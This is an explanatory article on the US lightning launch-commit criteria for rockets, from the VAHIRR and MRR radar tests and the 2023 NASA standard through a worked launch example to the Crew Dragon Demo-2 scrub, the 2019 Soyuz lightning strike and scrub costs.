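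The 2009 revision also extended the VAHIRR exception to debris clouds and reduced the required distance between a rocket and a debris cloud from 5 to 3 nautical miles (5.6 km). A cloud no longer counted as an anvil unless its parent convective cloud had reached the −10 °C level, because a cloud with a warmer top is unlikely to have become strongly charged.

The revision also tightened the rule in some cases. Under the earlier rule, a rocket could pass just outside an attached anvil after three hours without lightning. From 2009, it had to stay more than 3 nautical miles away however long the team waited, unless VAHIRR was low. A launch site that could not calculate VAHIRR could therefore no longer fly a rocket closer than that by waiting three hours.

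The new 3-mile distance came from measurements taken as the Citation entered and left clouds. Analysts sorted the readings into bands 1.2 km wide, from about 12.6 km inside the cloud edge to 12.6 km outside. No reading outside an anvil or debris cloud exceeded 3 kV/m, even when the field inside did, except on one pass that the analysts discarded because another cloud was too close. The field outside also showed no consistent change with distance from the edge. Willett and colleagues think the aircraft was mostly measuring a background field unrelated to the cloud, though they could not rule out that it was still too close for the cloud's own field to weaken noticeably.

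Francis Merceret of Kennedy Space Center first argued for the shorter distance in an internal memo. The column used to calculate VAHIRR extends 5.5 km, or about 3 nautical miles, to each side of its centre. If the flight path stays farther than this from a cloud, the column around it contains no echo. The rocket should therefore be safer there than inside a cloud that passes the VAHIRR test, though some panel members were not convinced.

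Merceret also fitted a bell curve to 74 readings taken 6 to 12 km outside strongly charged clouds and estimated the chance of a field above 3 kV/m at less than 5 in a billion. He warned that the sample was too small to support strong conclusions about such rare events. O'Brien and Walterscheid then fitted a Weibull curve to each distance band and found a chance of less than one in a billion, even in the band next to the cloud.

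So few flights cannot establish a risk of one in a billion, and that number mainly reflects the shape of the curve. The direct evidence for a shorter distance is still good, because the measured fields were weak near clouds known to contain strong ones. The analysts thought that less than 1 km might be enough, but the panel kept 3 nautical miles to allow for statistical uncertainty. Nearly all the passes were horizontal, so little is known about the field directly above or below an anvil. This matters less for a rocket being launched, which passes a nearby cloud at every height, than for a vehicle returning over the top of one.

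The 3-mile limit would be unsafe around an active storm, but the separate rule for storms still keeps rockets up to 10 nautical miles away. In practice, the shorter limit applies only to the outer parts of an attached anvil.

### The savings, and the end of the rule on fields aloft

Before the 2009 revision, Roeder and McNamara estimated that the 2005 exception would increase launch opportunities by an average of 30 per cent when anvils were present, and by up to 800 per cent in extreme cases. They expected it to save only $75,000 a year. A scrub then cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million, so this was equivalent to avoiding one scrub roughly every two to 13 years.

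The Atlas launch of 23 November 2009 saved $1.4 million by avoiding a one-day scrub, equal to almost 19 years of the benefit that Roeder and McNamara had predicted. The two figures are compatible because the prediction was an average over many years, including long periods in which the exception makes no difference. The Atlas case shows that the new rules could save a launch day, but not how often they do.

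The same revision deleted the rule on electric fields aloft. In principle, this rule was the best of the exceptions because it depended on the hazard itself, but it required knowing the field along the whole flight path at once, so no launch team had been able to use it. The research flights confirmed that the field could change quickly as an aircraft crossed an anvil, so a few measurements could easily miss a dangerous region.

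Deleting the rule did not reduce launch opportunities or protection. The aircraft had proved more useful for research than for countdowns, because a limited number of flights could show how the electric field was related to the radar echo. Launch teams could then use that relationship on any day without flying an aircraft. The 45th Weather Squadron was acquiring a dual-polarization radar, which sends out pulses in two orientations and can reveal more about the shape and alignment of ice particles. McNamara and colleagues hoped it might eventually allow forecasters to infer fields aloft, but expected this to require a third aircraft campaign.

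### Why MRR replaced VAHIRR

VAHIRR worked well in research but was hard to calculate during a countdown, and none of the radars at the ranges produced it automatically. From October 2004, instructions for forecasters included a manual method that gave an upper bound on VAHIRR. This method was safe but cumbersome, and its overestimates ruled out some anvils that would have passed on the true value. An automatic product would have needed exceptionally thorough testing, because forecasters could not easily check the complex calculation by hand.

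Measuring thickness was the main technical problem, because a weather radar scans at a series of fixed angles and leaves gaps between them, especially high up. With one common NEXRAD pattern, the gap between the two highest beams is more than 2 km at a distance of 50 km, so a cloud top at 16.5 km would appear to be at 15 km. The radar would then underestimate the thickness and therefore VAHIRR, which could make a dangerous anvil seem safe. Radars with different scanning patterns could also give different values for the same cloud.

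The panel asked a few people to search the second campaign's data for a simpler measure. They found only one that seemed practical and reliable, the Maximum Radar Reflectivity (MRR), which is the largest reflectivity in the same 11 km wide column between 5 km altitude and the cloud top seen by radar. In August 2014, the panel recommended replacing VAHIRR with MRR and allowing the exceptions for anvil and debris clouds when MRR is below 7.5 dBZ. The requirement for a cold cloud stayed in place, as did the conditions that exclude nearby storm cores and recent lightning.

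The two measures can give different results. An anvil 5 km thick with a uniform reflectivity of 6 dBZ has a VAHIRR of 30 dBZ-km, three times the old limit, but its MRR is only 6 dBZ, so it passes the new test. A thin anvil that averages 3 dBZ over a depth of 1 km but contains one spot of 12 dBZ has a VAHIRR of 3 dBZ-km, well within the old limit, but it fails the new test. MRR therefore omits the information about depth that had led the team to develop VAHIRR, but it responds to a single strong echo that an average might hide.

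For that trade to be safe, MRR has to indicate weak fields about as reliably as VAHIRR did. The flight data contained no fields of 3 kV/m or more when MRR was below about 10 dBZ. Analysts fitted a Weibull curve to the records with MRR up to 9 dBZ, then set the launch limit at 7.5 dBZ to allow for errors in radar calibration and rounding. The estimated chance of a field above 3 kV/m was 9 in 100,000 for anvils and about 2 in 100 million for debris clouds.

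Unlike the VAHIRR estimate, the anvil estimate met the target, though narrowly. With data from the WSR-74C radar alone, the anvil estimate was 1.4 in 10,000, slightly above the target. The upper end of the uncertainty range for the combined data was 28 in 10,000.

A simpler calculation shows how much these estimates depend on the fitted curve. The anvil analysis used 580 records, equivalent to about 58 independent samples. If a danger never appears in n independent trials, the data rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a probability greater than about 3/n. Here that is

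3 ÷ 58 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent.

The difference between 5 per cent and 0.9 in 10,000 therefore comes entirely from the assumption that strong fields become rare in the way the curve predicts. That assumption is plausible because the curve fits the measured fields well, and there is a physical reason to expect weaker fields where there are fewer large ice particles. But it is a much weaker basis for confidence than 10,000 safe flights through such clouds would be.

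Using MRR probably led to few lost launch opportunities. Almost the same number of anvil records met the looser limits the analysts used for each measure, 584 for VAHIRR and 580 for MRR, although the filters differed slightly. Willett and colleagues regard such counts as only a rough guide to how often a rule would allow a launch. Forecasters could also calculate MRR directly, so they no longer lost opportunities because of an overestimate.

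### How far the Florida data apply

These exceptions rest mainly on data from Florida, and clouds elsewhere may behave differently. Updraft strength, droplet size, the particles on which droplets form, and the change of wind with height all affect how quickly a cloud becomes charged, and all vary with location and season. A given radar reflectivity may therefore correspond to different electric fields in different places.

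In Florida, a weak echo usually means that few large ice particles have arrived from the storm and that they brought little charge. But in New Mexico anvils, screening layers strengthened the fields inside without the usual collisions between ice crystals and graupel. If this can happen in an anvil with few large particles, the relationship could fail dangerously, with a strong field in a cloud that has a low MRR. The New Mexico observations did not test the 7.5 dBZ limit, so they do not establish that this happens.

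Debris clouds are also a concern because nobody has studied them adequately in most locations. In Florida, debris clouds had the most reassuring statistics but the smallest sample. A decaying storm can also keep separating charge in weak updrafts or where ice is melting. How quickly it loses its existing charge depends on its rainfall, its particles and the air that mixes into it.

The panel considered these regional differences when it set the limits. Its safety margins may cover them, though nobody has measured how much of the margins these differences use up. Flights through anvils near Vandenberg or Kwajalein, with the same instruments and a well-calibrated radar, would test the limit directly. Until then, launch teams at other sites have less evidence than the team at Cape Canaveral that an anvil with an MRR below 7.5 dBZ is safe.

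## Thick clouds and the 2023 standard, worked through for one launch

NASA approved the current version of the lightning rules, NASA-STD-4010A, on 12 September 2023. It replaced the agency's first formal lightning standard, issued in June 2017. One of the main changes was to extend MRR, the radar measure developed for anvil clouds, to thick cloud layers. Launch limits for such layers date back to 1970, but researchers still have few measurements of the electric fields inside them.

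### The ten criteria

The table summarises the criteria in the order of the standard. Distances are measured from the flight path in nautical miles (1 nmi is 1.85 km). Except under the last criterion, a cloud counts only if it is "non-transparent", meaning that it blurs or hides what is behind it or returns a radar echo of at least 0 dBZ.

| Criterion | No launch | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
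| Lightning | For 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nmi, or after lightning from a thunderstorm with any part within 10 nmi | For a flash that strays from a cloud more than 10 nmi away: field mills near the flash and the path below 1,000 V/m for 15 minutes |
| Surface electric fields | For 15 minutes after a reading of 1,000 V/m or more within 5 nmi | Below 1,500 V/m: no clouds within 10 nmi, or only warm ones. At 1,500 V/m or more: a single high mill and no clouds within 10 nmi |
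| Cumulus clouds | Through a cloud with its top at +5 °C or colder; within 5 nmi if the top is at −10 °C or colder; within 10 nmi if it is at −20 °C or colder | Top warmer than −5 °C, no precipitation, and surface fields between −100 and +500 V/m for 15 minutes |
| Attached anvil clouds | Through or within 3 nmi; at 3 to 5 nmi for 3 hours after lightning; at 5 to 10 nmi for 30 minutes | Nearby anvil entirely colder than 0 °C and, for paths within 3 nmi, MRR below 7.5 dBZ |
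| Detached anvil clouds | Through, until 3 hours after detachment and 4 hours after lightning in the anvil; within 3 nmi for 3 hours after lightning; at 3 to 10 nmi for 30 minutes | As for attached anvils. Weak surface fields and radar echoes can also cut the 3-hour wait outside the cloud to 30 minutes |
| Debris clouds | Through or within 3 nmi, for 3 hours after the cloud forms, detaches or last produces lightning | Nearby cloud entirely colder than 0 °C and MRR below 7.5 dBZ; outside the cloud, weak surface fields and echoes are enough |
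| Disturbed weather, such as fronts and squall lines | Through an associated cloud, if the system has tops colder than 0 °C and there is moderate or melting precipitation within 5 nmi | None |
| Thick cloud layers | Through a layer at least 1.4 km (4,500 ft) thick with any part between 0 °C and −20 °C, or a layer connected to one within 5 nmi | High, cold ice cloud; no echo of 0 dBZ or more within 5 nmi; or MRR below 7.5 dBZ for an hour |
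| Smoke plumes | Through a cumulus cloud growing from smoke, until 60 minutes after it detaches | None |
| Triboelectrification (charging by ice particles) | Through any cloud at −10 °C or colder, at 910 m/s or less | Treated vehicle surfaces, or proof that discharges would be harmless |

The 2023 standard also broadened the definition of the flight path. The 2017 definition allowed for ordinary errors in guidance and performance. The new one adds the region that a malfunctioning rocket could reach while a flight safety system vulnerable to lightning might still be active.

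### What the operator has to prove

To provide "clear and convincing evidence", the operator must have the equipment and procedures needed to check all ten criteria, but not every instrument that might help. In the 2008 edition of the federal regulations, the FAA's *Natural and Triggered Lightning Flight Commit Criteria* limited the requirement to necessary equipment and explained that a field mill could increase launch opportunities. An operator without one can still launch under a clear sky, but cannot use any exception that depends on an electric field reading.

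An operator that uses an instrument to gain launch opportunities must also accept its unfavourable readings. NASA's 2017 standard separately prohibited switching off available instruments to appear compliant and leaving radar readings out of an MRR calculation. The 2023 standard gives both as examples under a broader requirement to evaluate all applicable measurements, which also covers an operator that leaves an instrument running but ignores its readings.

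Similar logic applies when observations disagree. If a ground sensor, a radar or a trained observer detects precipitation, the team must accept the detection even if another method finds none. If a cloud looks transparent but returns an echo of 0 dBZ, the team must treat it as non-transparent. These provisions would have prevented the habit, reported among launch teams in 1987, of gathering data until they got a favourable answer.

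An operator that proposes an alternative limit has to show just as clearly and convincingly that it is safe enough. NASA programmes can also adapt the standard, but only with formal approval from the agency's technical authority and a written change to the programme's requirements. Both routes require preparation well before a countdown.

The Good Sense Rule still covers hazards that the ten criteria do not name. The 2009 rules listed it as an eleventh criterion, while the later standards put the same duty in the introduction to the other ten.

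### Why the thick-cloud rule stops safe launches

Willett and colleagues base the thick-cloud rule mainly on measurements Soviet scientists made while flying through many layer clouds. The maximum electric field increased from low, shallow stratus to deep, rain-bearing nimbostratus, and thicker clouds of the same type tended to have stronger fields. Layers at least 2 km thick posed a significant threat. The panel set the limit at 1.4 km to be cautious, and applied it to layers with any part between 0 °C and −20 °C, where strong charging can occur.

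The rule also covers a thin layer connected to a thick one within 5 nautical miles, because charge produced in the thick layer might spread into the thin one. The 5-nautical-mile distance is carried over from earlier rules and lacks full statistical support.

A cloud layer's thickness is a crude guide to its charge. McNamara and colleagues say the rule always warns when there is danger but has a false-alarm rate "much higher than 80%", meaning that well over four in five of the layers that stopped a launch would have been safe to fly through. They call the rule a frequent cause of scrubs and delays.

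Such a high rate does not by itself justify dropping the rule. If exactly 80 per cent of the alarms were false, one forbidden layer in five would be dangerous. Launching through 10,000 of them could cause up to

10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 strikes,

compared with the ranges' target of no more than one. The true number would be lower, because the false-alarm rate is higher than 80 per cent and a dangerous field does not always lead to a strike. Still, about 99.99 per cent of the alarms would have to be false before launching through every forbidden layer met the target. A useful exception therefore has to identify which layers are safe.

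The drought during the second aircraft campaign left that question open, even though the team had scheduled flights for a season when thick layers are usually common. McNamara and colleagues recommended a third aircraft campaign devoted to these clouds. The evidence published since then comes mostly from radars and instruments on the ground.

### Three versions of the rule

The rules approved in October 2009, which McNamara and colleagues reprinted in full, contained one exception, for cirriform layers (high clouds made of ice) that had never been associated with convective clouds, were entirely at −15 °C or colder, and showed no sign of liquid water. At −15 °C, the supercooled water needed for strong charging has probably frozen if there is no convection to replenish it.

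The panel recommended a radar exception to the thick-cloud rule in August 2014, and NASA included it in the 2017 standard. It applied if the layer contained no echo of 0 dBZ or more within 5 nautical miles of the flight path. Willett and colleagues support the exception partly because the other criteria already cover layers that contain cumulus towers, belong to a front or produce strong fields at the ground, which leaves only layers with no known history of charging. A weak echo also makes new charging unlikely.

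They had only limited measurements to support this reasoning. According to an unpublished 1996 analysis, the aircraft of the first campaign measured no strong fields in thick layers with weak echoes. Willett and colleagues acknowledge that no conclusive statistical study existed and call the exception "very conservative".

The 2023 standard kept that exception and added one based on MRR. The thick-cloud rule no longer applies if MRR has stayed below 7.5 dBZ for the past hour at every point within 2 nautical miles of the flight path. Because the column used to calculate MRR extends 3 nautical miles to each side, the test reaches about 5 nautical miles from the path, the same distance as the older exception. But it accepts a radar return up to

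10^(7.5/10) ≈ 5.6 times

as strong. It also ignores echoes below the 0 °C level, which would defeat the older exception.

NASA tightened the rule in other ways. The 2017 standard combined two layers only when continuous cloud joined them. The 2023 standard also combines them when precipitation falls from one to the other, and it measures from the base of the lower layer to the top of the upper one. If snow falls across a 0.5 km gap between two layers that are each 0.5 km thick, they count as one layer 1.5 km thick, which is enough to stop a launch. Cumulus clouds that grow from smoke can now add to a layer's thickness.

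### How strong is the evidence for the MRR exception?

The 2016 *Rationales* predates the MRR exception for thick layers and does not explain it. The panel probably carried over the 7.5 dBZ limit from anvil and debris clouds, which have the same limit.

There is a reasonable case for doing so, because an anvil starts with charge from a storm, whereas an ordinary layer must generate its own. If few anvils with such weak echoes contain strong fields, layers with equally weak echoes should be no more likely to contain them. However, the anvil exception also requires the nearby cloud to be entirely colder than 0 °C, because melting ice might generate charge. The thick-cloud exception lets the layer extend below the 0 °C level, where MRR does not measure it. A weak echo above that level suggests that little ice is available to melt, and the hour-long requirement adds some protection, but the anvil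 flights did not test this situation.

Studies of thick cloud layers have been small. *Development and Analysis of a Thick Cloud Layers Database* (Ringhausen, 2020) examined 11 cases from 2012 to 2020 in which weather over the Cape violated the rule. Ringhausen, then a NASA intern, called the rule one of the least researched of the ten criteria. The electric field at the ground exceeded fair-weather values in only three cases, with a highest reading of about 800 V/m, and in all three the weather also violated at least one other criterion. On the five days when only the thick-cloud rule applied, readings never rose above about 250 V/m.

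These results are consistent with many false alarms, but they do not test the new exception, because every case had a maximum MRR of at least 8 dBZ, which is just above the limit. Ringhausen also did not find a clear relationship between MRR and the electric field. The strongest field occurred with an MRR of about 16 dBZ, while a layer that reached 21 dBZ produced only 150 V/m.

The radar often identified vertically aligned ice, which strong electric fields usually cause, in clouds that seemed to have weak fields. Ringhausen suggested that the radar method overestimated aligned ice or that the field mills on the ground missed fields inside the clouds. If the mills missed those fields, some of the alarms counted as false were correct.

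Carey, Koontz and Cummins later compared radar data with field-mill readings for 20 thick layers in *Polarimetric Radar Characteristics of Weakly Electrified Clouds over the Eastern Range* (2023). Eight layers produced more than 1,000 V/m at the ground, and all eight had a maximum reflectivity above 20 dBZ. Five of them contained cumulus clouds or belonged to disturbed weather. Carey and colleagues suggested that the MRR limit might rise from 7.5 dBZ to around 20 dBZ, but wanted more cases first. Carey and Cummins are members of the Lightning Advisory Panel.

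A limit of 20 dBZ would have little margin. One of the three layers that produced strong fields without other cloud types reached only 21.8 dBZ. When the ranges redefined the edge of a cloud, they added a margin of 5 dBZ, and the same margin here would put the limit at about 17 dBZ. The sample is also far too small to show that clouds below 20 dBZ meet the safety target. At most 12 of the 20 layers can have been below that value. None of those 12 produced a strong field at the ground, but this rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a probability above about

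3 ÷ 12 = 0.25, or 25 per cent.

An operator that proposed 20 dBZ as an alternative limit on this evidence would be unlikely to meet the standard's test.

### One launch under three texts

Suppose a rocket's path crosses a cloud layer 1.8 km thick, with its base at the 0 °C level and its top at −12 °C. The layer did not form from a cumulus cloud or thunderstorm, and it contains no rain or snow. For the past hour, MRR has been 5 dBZ on the flight path and no higher within 2 nautical miles of it, and the field mills have read 400 V/m. The last lightning was 14 nautical miles from the path.

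The team first needs to know where the storm is. A flash can travel far from its cloud, so a storm with lightning 14 nautical miles away could still have an edge within 10. The team would then have to wait 30 minutes after the storm's latest flash, wherever the flash went. If the whole storm, including its anvil, is more than 10 nautical miles away, the launch meets the lightning criterion in all three texts.

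It also meets the criterion for surface fields, because 400 V/m is below 1,000 V/m. The cumulus rule does not apply to the layer, and the storm is beyond the longest distance in that rule. There is no smoke, and no front, trough or squall line is present, so the disturbed-weather rule does not apply either. Under the 2023 standard, clouds lifted by a sea breeze, which are common at the Cape, do not count as disturbed weather.

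The three rules for anvils and debris clouds depend on the layer's history. The team has watched this layer develop and knows that it is neither an anvil nor a debris cloud. If the team were unsure whether the layer had come from the storm, it would have to apply every rule that might be relevant. If the layer were an attached anvil, the team could not launch even with an MRR of 5 dBZ, because the layer's base is at 0 °C and the exception requires the nearby cloud to be colder than that. A debris cloud could require a wait of up to three hours.

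That leaves the thick-cloud rule. The layer is thicker than 1.4 km and contains temperatures between 0 °C and −20 °C, so the launch needs an exception.

- **2009.** The layer is too warm for the exception for cirriform clouds, so the launch cannot go ahead. Its VAHIRR could be no more than 5 dBZ × 1.8 km = 9 dBZ-km, which was below the limit for anvils, but the 2009 rules did not allow VAHIRR for thick layers.
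- **2017.** The radar exception requires all echoes within 5 nautical miles to be below 0 dBZ. An MRR of 5 dBZ means that an echo of that strength exists somewhere in the column around the path. The farthest corner of the column is 5.5 km × √2 ≈ 7.8 km away, or 4.2 nautical miles, so the exception fails.
- **2023.** MRR has stayed below 7.5 dBZ for an hour over the required area. The thick-cloud exception applies, provided that the team may use MRR.

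Under the standard, the team may evaluate MRR only at points on the flight path that are more than 10 nautical miles from any echo of 35 dBZ or more at or above the 0 °C level, and from any lightning in the previous five minutes. The storm and its lightning are both farther away than that. The radar must also be able to detect the layer. It cannot detect anything in the cone directly above its highest beam, and heavy rain between the radar and a cloud can make the echo look weaker and the cloud look safer than it is. This example assumes that neither problem affects the reading.

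The 2017 version of the 35 dBZ condition counted strong echoes from 4 km upward, whatever the temperature. The new version uses the 0 °C level instead, which makes it stricter in cold weather. In one winter case that Carey and colleagues studied, the 0 °C level was at 1.8 km. A strong echo at 3 km that day would rule out MRR under the new condition but not under the 2017 one. In summer, when the 0 °C level is near 5 km, the new condition is slightly looser.

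| | 2009 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick cloud layers | Violated | Violated | Met through the MRR exception |
| Triboelectrification, untreated rocket | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| The other eight criteria | Met | Met | Met |
| Can an untreated rocket launch? | No | No | No |
| Can a treated rocket launch? | No | No | Yes |

### Charging by ice particles

The untreated rocket fails because the top of the layer is colder than −10 °C. If the temperature falls evenly with height, the cloud reaches −10 °C about 1.5 km above its base, so the triboelectrification rule applies to the top 300 m. The rocket would be moving far too slowly there to meet the 910 m/s threshold for exemption. Apollo 12, for example, climbed from about 1,950 m to 4,400 m in 15.5 seconds, an average of roughly 160 m/s.

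Triboelectrification can charge a rocket even in an uncharged cloud. When an ice particle hits the rocket and bounces off, charge passes between them, usually leaving the rocket negative. The rocket's voltage can reach tens or hundreds of kilovolts. Instruments on one Titan recorded about −100 kilovolts as the rocket passed through rain, then a discharge, then further charging to about 10 kilovolts. MRR identifies clouds with weak electric fields, but those clouds can still contain plenty of ice, so MRR cannot rule out this hazard.

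The danger comes from sparks on the rocket. Charge may build up on an insulating surface until it discharges, or on separate metal parts until a spark jumps between them. Either can disturb the electronics inside. Willett and colleagues cite the first Europa II, a European rocket that exploded 150 seconds after launch from French Guiana. A commission of enquiry blamed its guidance system, which had failed because of interference of only a few volts. The charge probably came from the engine rather than from ice, but either source could cause sparks between poorly connected parts.

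The rule's temperature limit reflects the fact that ice crystals are uncommon in clouds that are everywhere warmer than −10 °C. Its speed limit comes from laboratory experiments and supersonic flights. Above about 910 m/s, an impact has enough energy to melt the crystal completely, and the charging stops. A simple calculation supports that figure. The energy of each kilogram of ice striking at this speed is

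½ × (910 m/s)² ≈ 414,000 joules.

Warming a kilogram of ice from −10 °C and melting it takes about 355,000 joules.

Surface treatment lets the charge flow away before it can cause a spark. Every surface that ice might hit must have a resistivity, or resistance to charge moving across it, below 10⁹ ohms per square. Metal parts on the surface must also be electrically connected to the rocket with a resistance below 10⁵ ohms. Alternatively, the operator can show by test or analysis that discharges would not harm the rocket or its spacecraft. These requirements are the same in all three texts, so a manufacturer can meet them once, long before launch day.

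For an untreated rocket, a small error in temperature could decide the outcome, because the triboelectrification rule would not apply if the top of the example layer were at −9 °C instead of −12 °C. *Verifying Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Temperature Levels* (Chamhitt, Herbster and colleagues, 2024) examines how well weather models predict the heights that matter for these rules.

### The Space Force and the FAA

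The Space Force applies the criteria through its range safety manual, SSCMAN 91-710. At the Cape, launch weather officers from the 45th Weather Squadron also forecast the chance of a violation. *Launch Forecast FAQs*, from Space Launch Delta 45, the Space Force unit at the Cape, explains that the published "probability of violation" covers the ten lightning rules and some mission-specific limits, such as surface winds. The decision to launch depends on the conditions the officers observe, so a team may not fly through a forbidden cloud even if the forecast probability of violation was only 10 per cent.

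For commercial launches, the 2023 standard cites two provisions of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Appendix G to Part 417 contains the FAA's version of the lightning criteria, and section 450.163(a)(1) covers reducing lightning hazards. NASA says that both the FAA's and the Space Force's regulations refer to its standard as a common source.

The FAA's version has not always kept up. When a regulation spells out each limit, the agency has to amend it to change one. Boucher reported in *DOT* (2011) that the FAA published an amendment to the lightning criteria in Part 417 on 8 June 2011, more than 19 months after the federal ranges adopted their 2009 rules. In 2016, Willett and colleagues noted that an earlier version still applied at spaceports under the FAA's jurisdiction and that Appendix G used VAHIRR, which the panel had recommended replacing two years before.

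NASA's standards website still listed the 2023 version as active in August 2026, with no later changes. The listing does not cover the Space Force manual or the FAA's regulations, which those agencies can amend separately. If a commercial operator's licence relied on criteria with only the 2009 exceptions, even the treated rocket in the example would have to wait for the layer to thin or move away.

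## Crew Dragon 2020 and Soyuz 2019: what scrubs cost and what the strike record shows

On 27 May 2020, SpaceX stopped the countdown for its first launch with astronauts because the weather at Kennedy Space Center broke several lightning rules. Exactly a year earlier, lightning had struck a Russian Soyuz rocket seconds after lift-off, and the rocket still delivered its satellite to orbit. The Soyuz flight could suggest that the American rules are too strict, but whether they are depends on what scrubs cost, how often rockets would trigger lightning without the rules, and how well a rocket can survive a strike.

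### The Demo-2 scrub

SpaceX's Demo-2 mission was to take Robert Behnken and Douglas Hurley to the International Space Station in a Crew Dragon capsule on a Falcon 9 rocket. No crew had launched into orbit from the United States since the last Space Shuttle flight in July 2011.

The weather was poor for much of the day, and rain, cumulus clouds, attached anvils, lightning and field-mill readings all broke launch limits at some point (NASA, 2020). The rain limit is separate from the lightning rules because operators set such limits for their own rockets. *So Close, But No Cigar* (2020) reports that three lightning violations remained late in the countdown: natural lightning, the field-mill readings and an attached anvil.

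Captain Jason Fontenot of the 45th Weather Squadron described the problem two days later in We Report Space's *Subtropical Ridge Won't Bring Good Weather Until Tuesday* (2020). The anvil overhead was still attached to a storm to the south. A flash just south of the site had started the 30-minute wait, and the field-mill readings were falling too slowly.

Lift-off was due at 4:33:35 p.m. Without an exception, the rules allowed a launch at that time only if the last nearby flash came by 4:03:35 and the last high field-mill reading by 4:18:35. According to Boucher (2020), SpaceX called the scrub 16 minutes and 53 seconds before lift-off, or at about 4:16:42, so the field-mill readings would have had to drop below the limit within the next two minutes. Waiting alone would not have cleared the anvil violation, because the anvil had to move away or return a weak enough radar echo.

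A weather officer said during the countdown that the weather would pass if the team could wait ten minutes beyond the launch time. Fontenot later said that the violations had lasted until 15 minutes after it. The team could not wait even ten minutes, because the station's orbit stays almost fixed in space while the Earth turns beneath it. At the latitude of the Cape, the ground moves east at about 408 m/s, so a ten-minute delay would have carried the pad

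408 m/s × 600 s ≈ 245 km

away from its planned position. A rocket can make up some of that distance by steering, but doing so takes propellant. Demo-2 had an instantaneous window, so it had to launch on time or wait for another day.

President Trump and Vice President Pence had come to watch, as President Nixon had for Apollo 12. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said people had asked him whether their presence would create pressure to launch. "If we are not ready to go, we simply do not go," he said, according to SpaceNews. The procedure also left visitors little room to influence the decision. Roeder and McNamara, writing in the mid-2000s, described a squadron weather team of up to eight people, all of whom had to agree that a launch met the rules. If any member had doubts, the team treated the rule as violated, and one member, the Launch Weather Director, had to approve any change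 back to "go".

The scrub was useful as a fuelled rehearsal with the astronauts aboard in full gear, which Bridenstine said NASA had never held before. The next launch opportunity was on 30 May, and during 27 May the forecast chance of acceptable weather for it fell from 60 to 40 per cent. The Falcon 9 lifted off on 30 May and carried both astronauts to the station.

### The Soyuz that survived

The Soyuz-2.1b lifted off from Plesetsk in northern Russia at 9:23 a.m. Moscow time on 27 May 2019, carrying a Glonass navigation satellite. Lightning struck it 14 seconds later, according to The Moscow Times (2019). TASS's *Lightning hits Soyuz carrier rocket during launch from Plesetsk spaceport* cites an unnamed space industry source who said that telemetry showed hits to the nose fairing and the third stage. Spaceflight Now (2019) reported that the satellite reached its orbit at about 19,100 km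 and that Russia's defence ministry said all its systems were working normally.

Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, posted real footage of the strike. A different video that later spread on social media is computer-generated, as Full Fact's *Video of Russian rocket struck by lightning is digital creation* explains.

Russian officials said little about the rules for the launch. *Soyuz 2-1b launches latest GLONASS-M satellite* (2019) reports that Soyuz rockets tend to launch in most weather and that conditions that day were particularly poor. TASS's source said that the rocket had lightning protection but did not describe it. The Soyuz family descends from the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a weapon that could launch only in good weather would have limited use. That may explain the tolerance for bad weather. However, the Soyuz-2 series replaced the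 older analogue flight controls with digital ones, so experience with earlier models is an uncertain guide to how its electronics respond to lightning.

Major-General Nikolai Nestechuk, who commanded the cosmodrome, called the flight further proof that lightning could not damage his forces' rockets. One survival is far too little evidence for that. Even if lightning destroyed 19 of every 20 Soyuz rockets it struck, this one would still have had a one-in-20 chance of surviving.

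Soyuz rockets have also flown from French Guiana, where the launch authorities are more cautious. CNES, the French space agency, rules out launches there when thunderstorms are forming near the launch zone. In December 2021, lightning interrupted a Soyuz countdown ten minutes before lift-off, according to Arianespace (2021), the company selling the launch. Spaceflight101's *Soyuz grounded by persistent Thunderstorms over French Guiana Launch Site* describes another attempt, which officials called off before fuelling because forecasters expected storms to last through the launch time. Soyuz operators have thus made different choices about lightning, so the Plesetsk launch does not show that engineers everywhere consider the rocket safe to fly through storms.

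### What scrubs cost

Weather causes more launch delays and scrubs than anything else, according to Roeder and McNamara. Citing a 1995 study, they write that the lightning rules scrubbed nearly 5 per cent of launches from the Cape and delayed 35 per cent. But in 1999, Roeder and colleagues wrote that all types of weather combined scrubbed or delayed one-third of countdowns. The lightning rules cannot cause more delays than all weather combined, so the two figures must cover different periods or define delays differently. The scrub rate is more reliable, because a separate 1999 analysis found a similar rate of 4.7 per cent. All these figures predate the major relaxations of the rules, so current rates may be lower.

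Roeder and McNamara also give enough information for a rough estimate of the annual cost. The squadron then supported about 30 launches a year, and a scrub cost from $150,000 to more than $1 million, depending on the rocket. With 5 per cent of launches scrubbed, and $1 million taken as the upper figure, the yearly total was

30 × 0.05 = 1.5 scrubs, or about $225,000 to $1.5 million.

At the top of that range, the rules cost $50,000 per launch. Atlas-Centaur 67 and its satellite had cost $161 million, so the rules would pay for their scrubs if they prevented one such loss in every

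$161 million ÷ $50,000 ≈ 3,200 launches.

This estimate leaves out some effects on each side. Scrubs can also delay later missions and put crews through repeated stressful countdowns. Some scrubs are more expensive, such as the one the new rules avoided for an Atlas in 2009. A lost rocket can endanger people on the ground and keep similar rockets from flying for months. Comparing 1987 prices with mid-2000s prices also makes the loss look smaller than it was.

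### No known strike since 1987

Roeder and McNamara wrote that no rocket launched under the modern rules had triggered lightning since AC-67. McCollum, Jones and Mack, in *NASA Manned Launch Vehicle Lightning Protection Development*, found no triggered strikes on an ascending Shuttle either. In a 2019 Spaceflight Now article that recalled earlier strikes, the latest American example was still AC-67. "No known strike" is the safer claim, because a harmless flash inside a cloud could go unnoticed. Nobody established whether lightning caused a telemetry problem on an Atlas in 1976.

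A record of n launches without a strike puts an upper limit on the risk. If each launch has a probability p of a strike, the chance of no strikes in n launches is about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n, as it was for the anvil measurements.

At 30 launches a year, the Cape would have supported about 540 between 1988 and 2005. That count is approximate, partly because it includes Trident missile tests, which followed different rules. Launch rates have since risen sharply. By 5 September 2026, SpaceX had flown 80 missions that year for its Starlink satellite network alone, according to Spaceflight Now. A generous estimate for the United States since 1987 is 2,000 orbital launches. The table shows what we could conclude from each record if none of the rockets had been struck.

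| Launches without a strike | Highest risk consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 25: Shuttle launches before the 1988 rules | 12 per cent |
| 540: estimated launches from the Cape, 1988 to 2005 | 56 in 10,000 |
| 2,000: generous US total since 1987 | 15 in 10,000 |
| 30,000: number needed to confirm the ranges' target | 1 in 10,000 |

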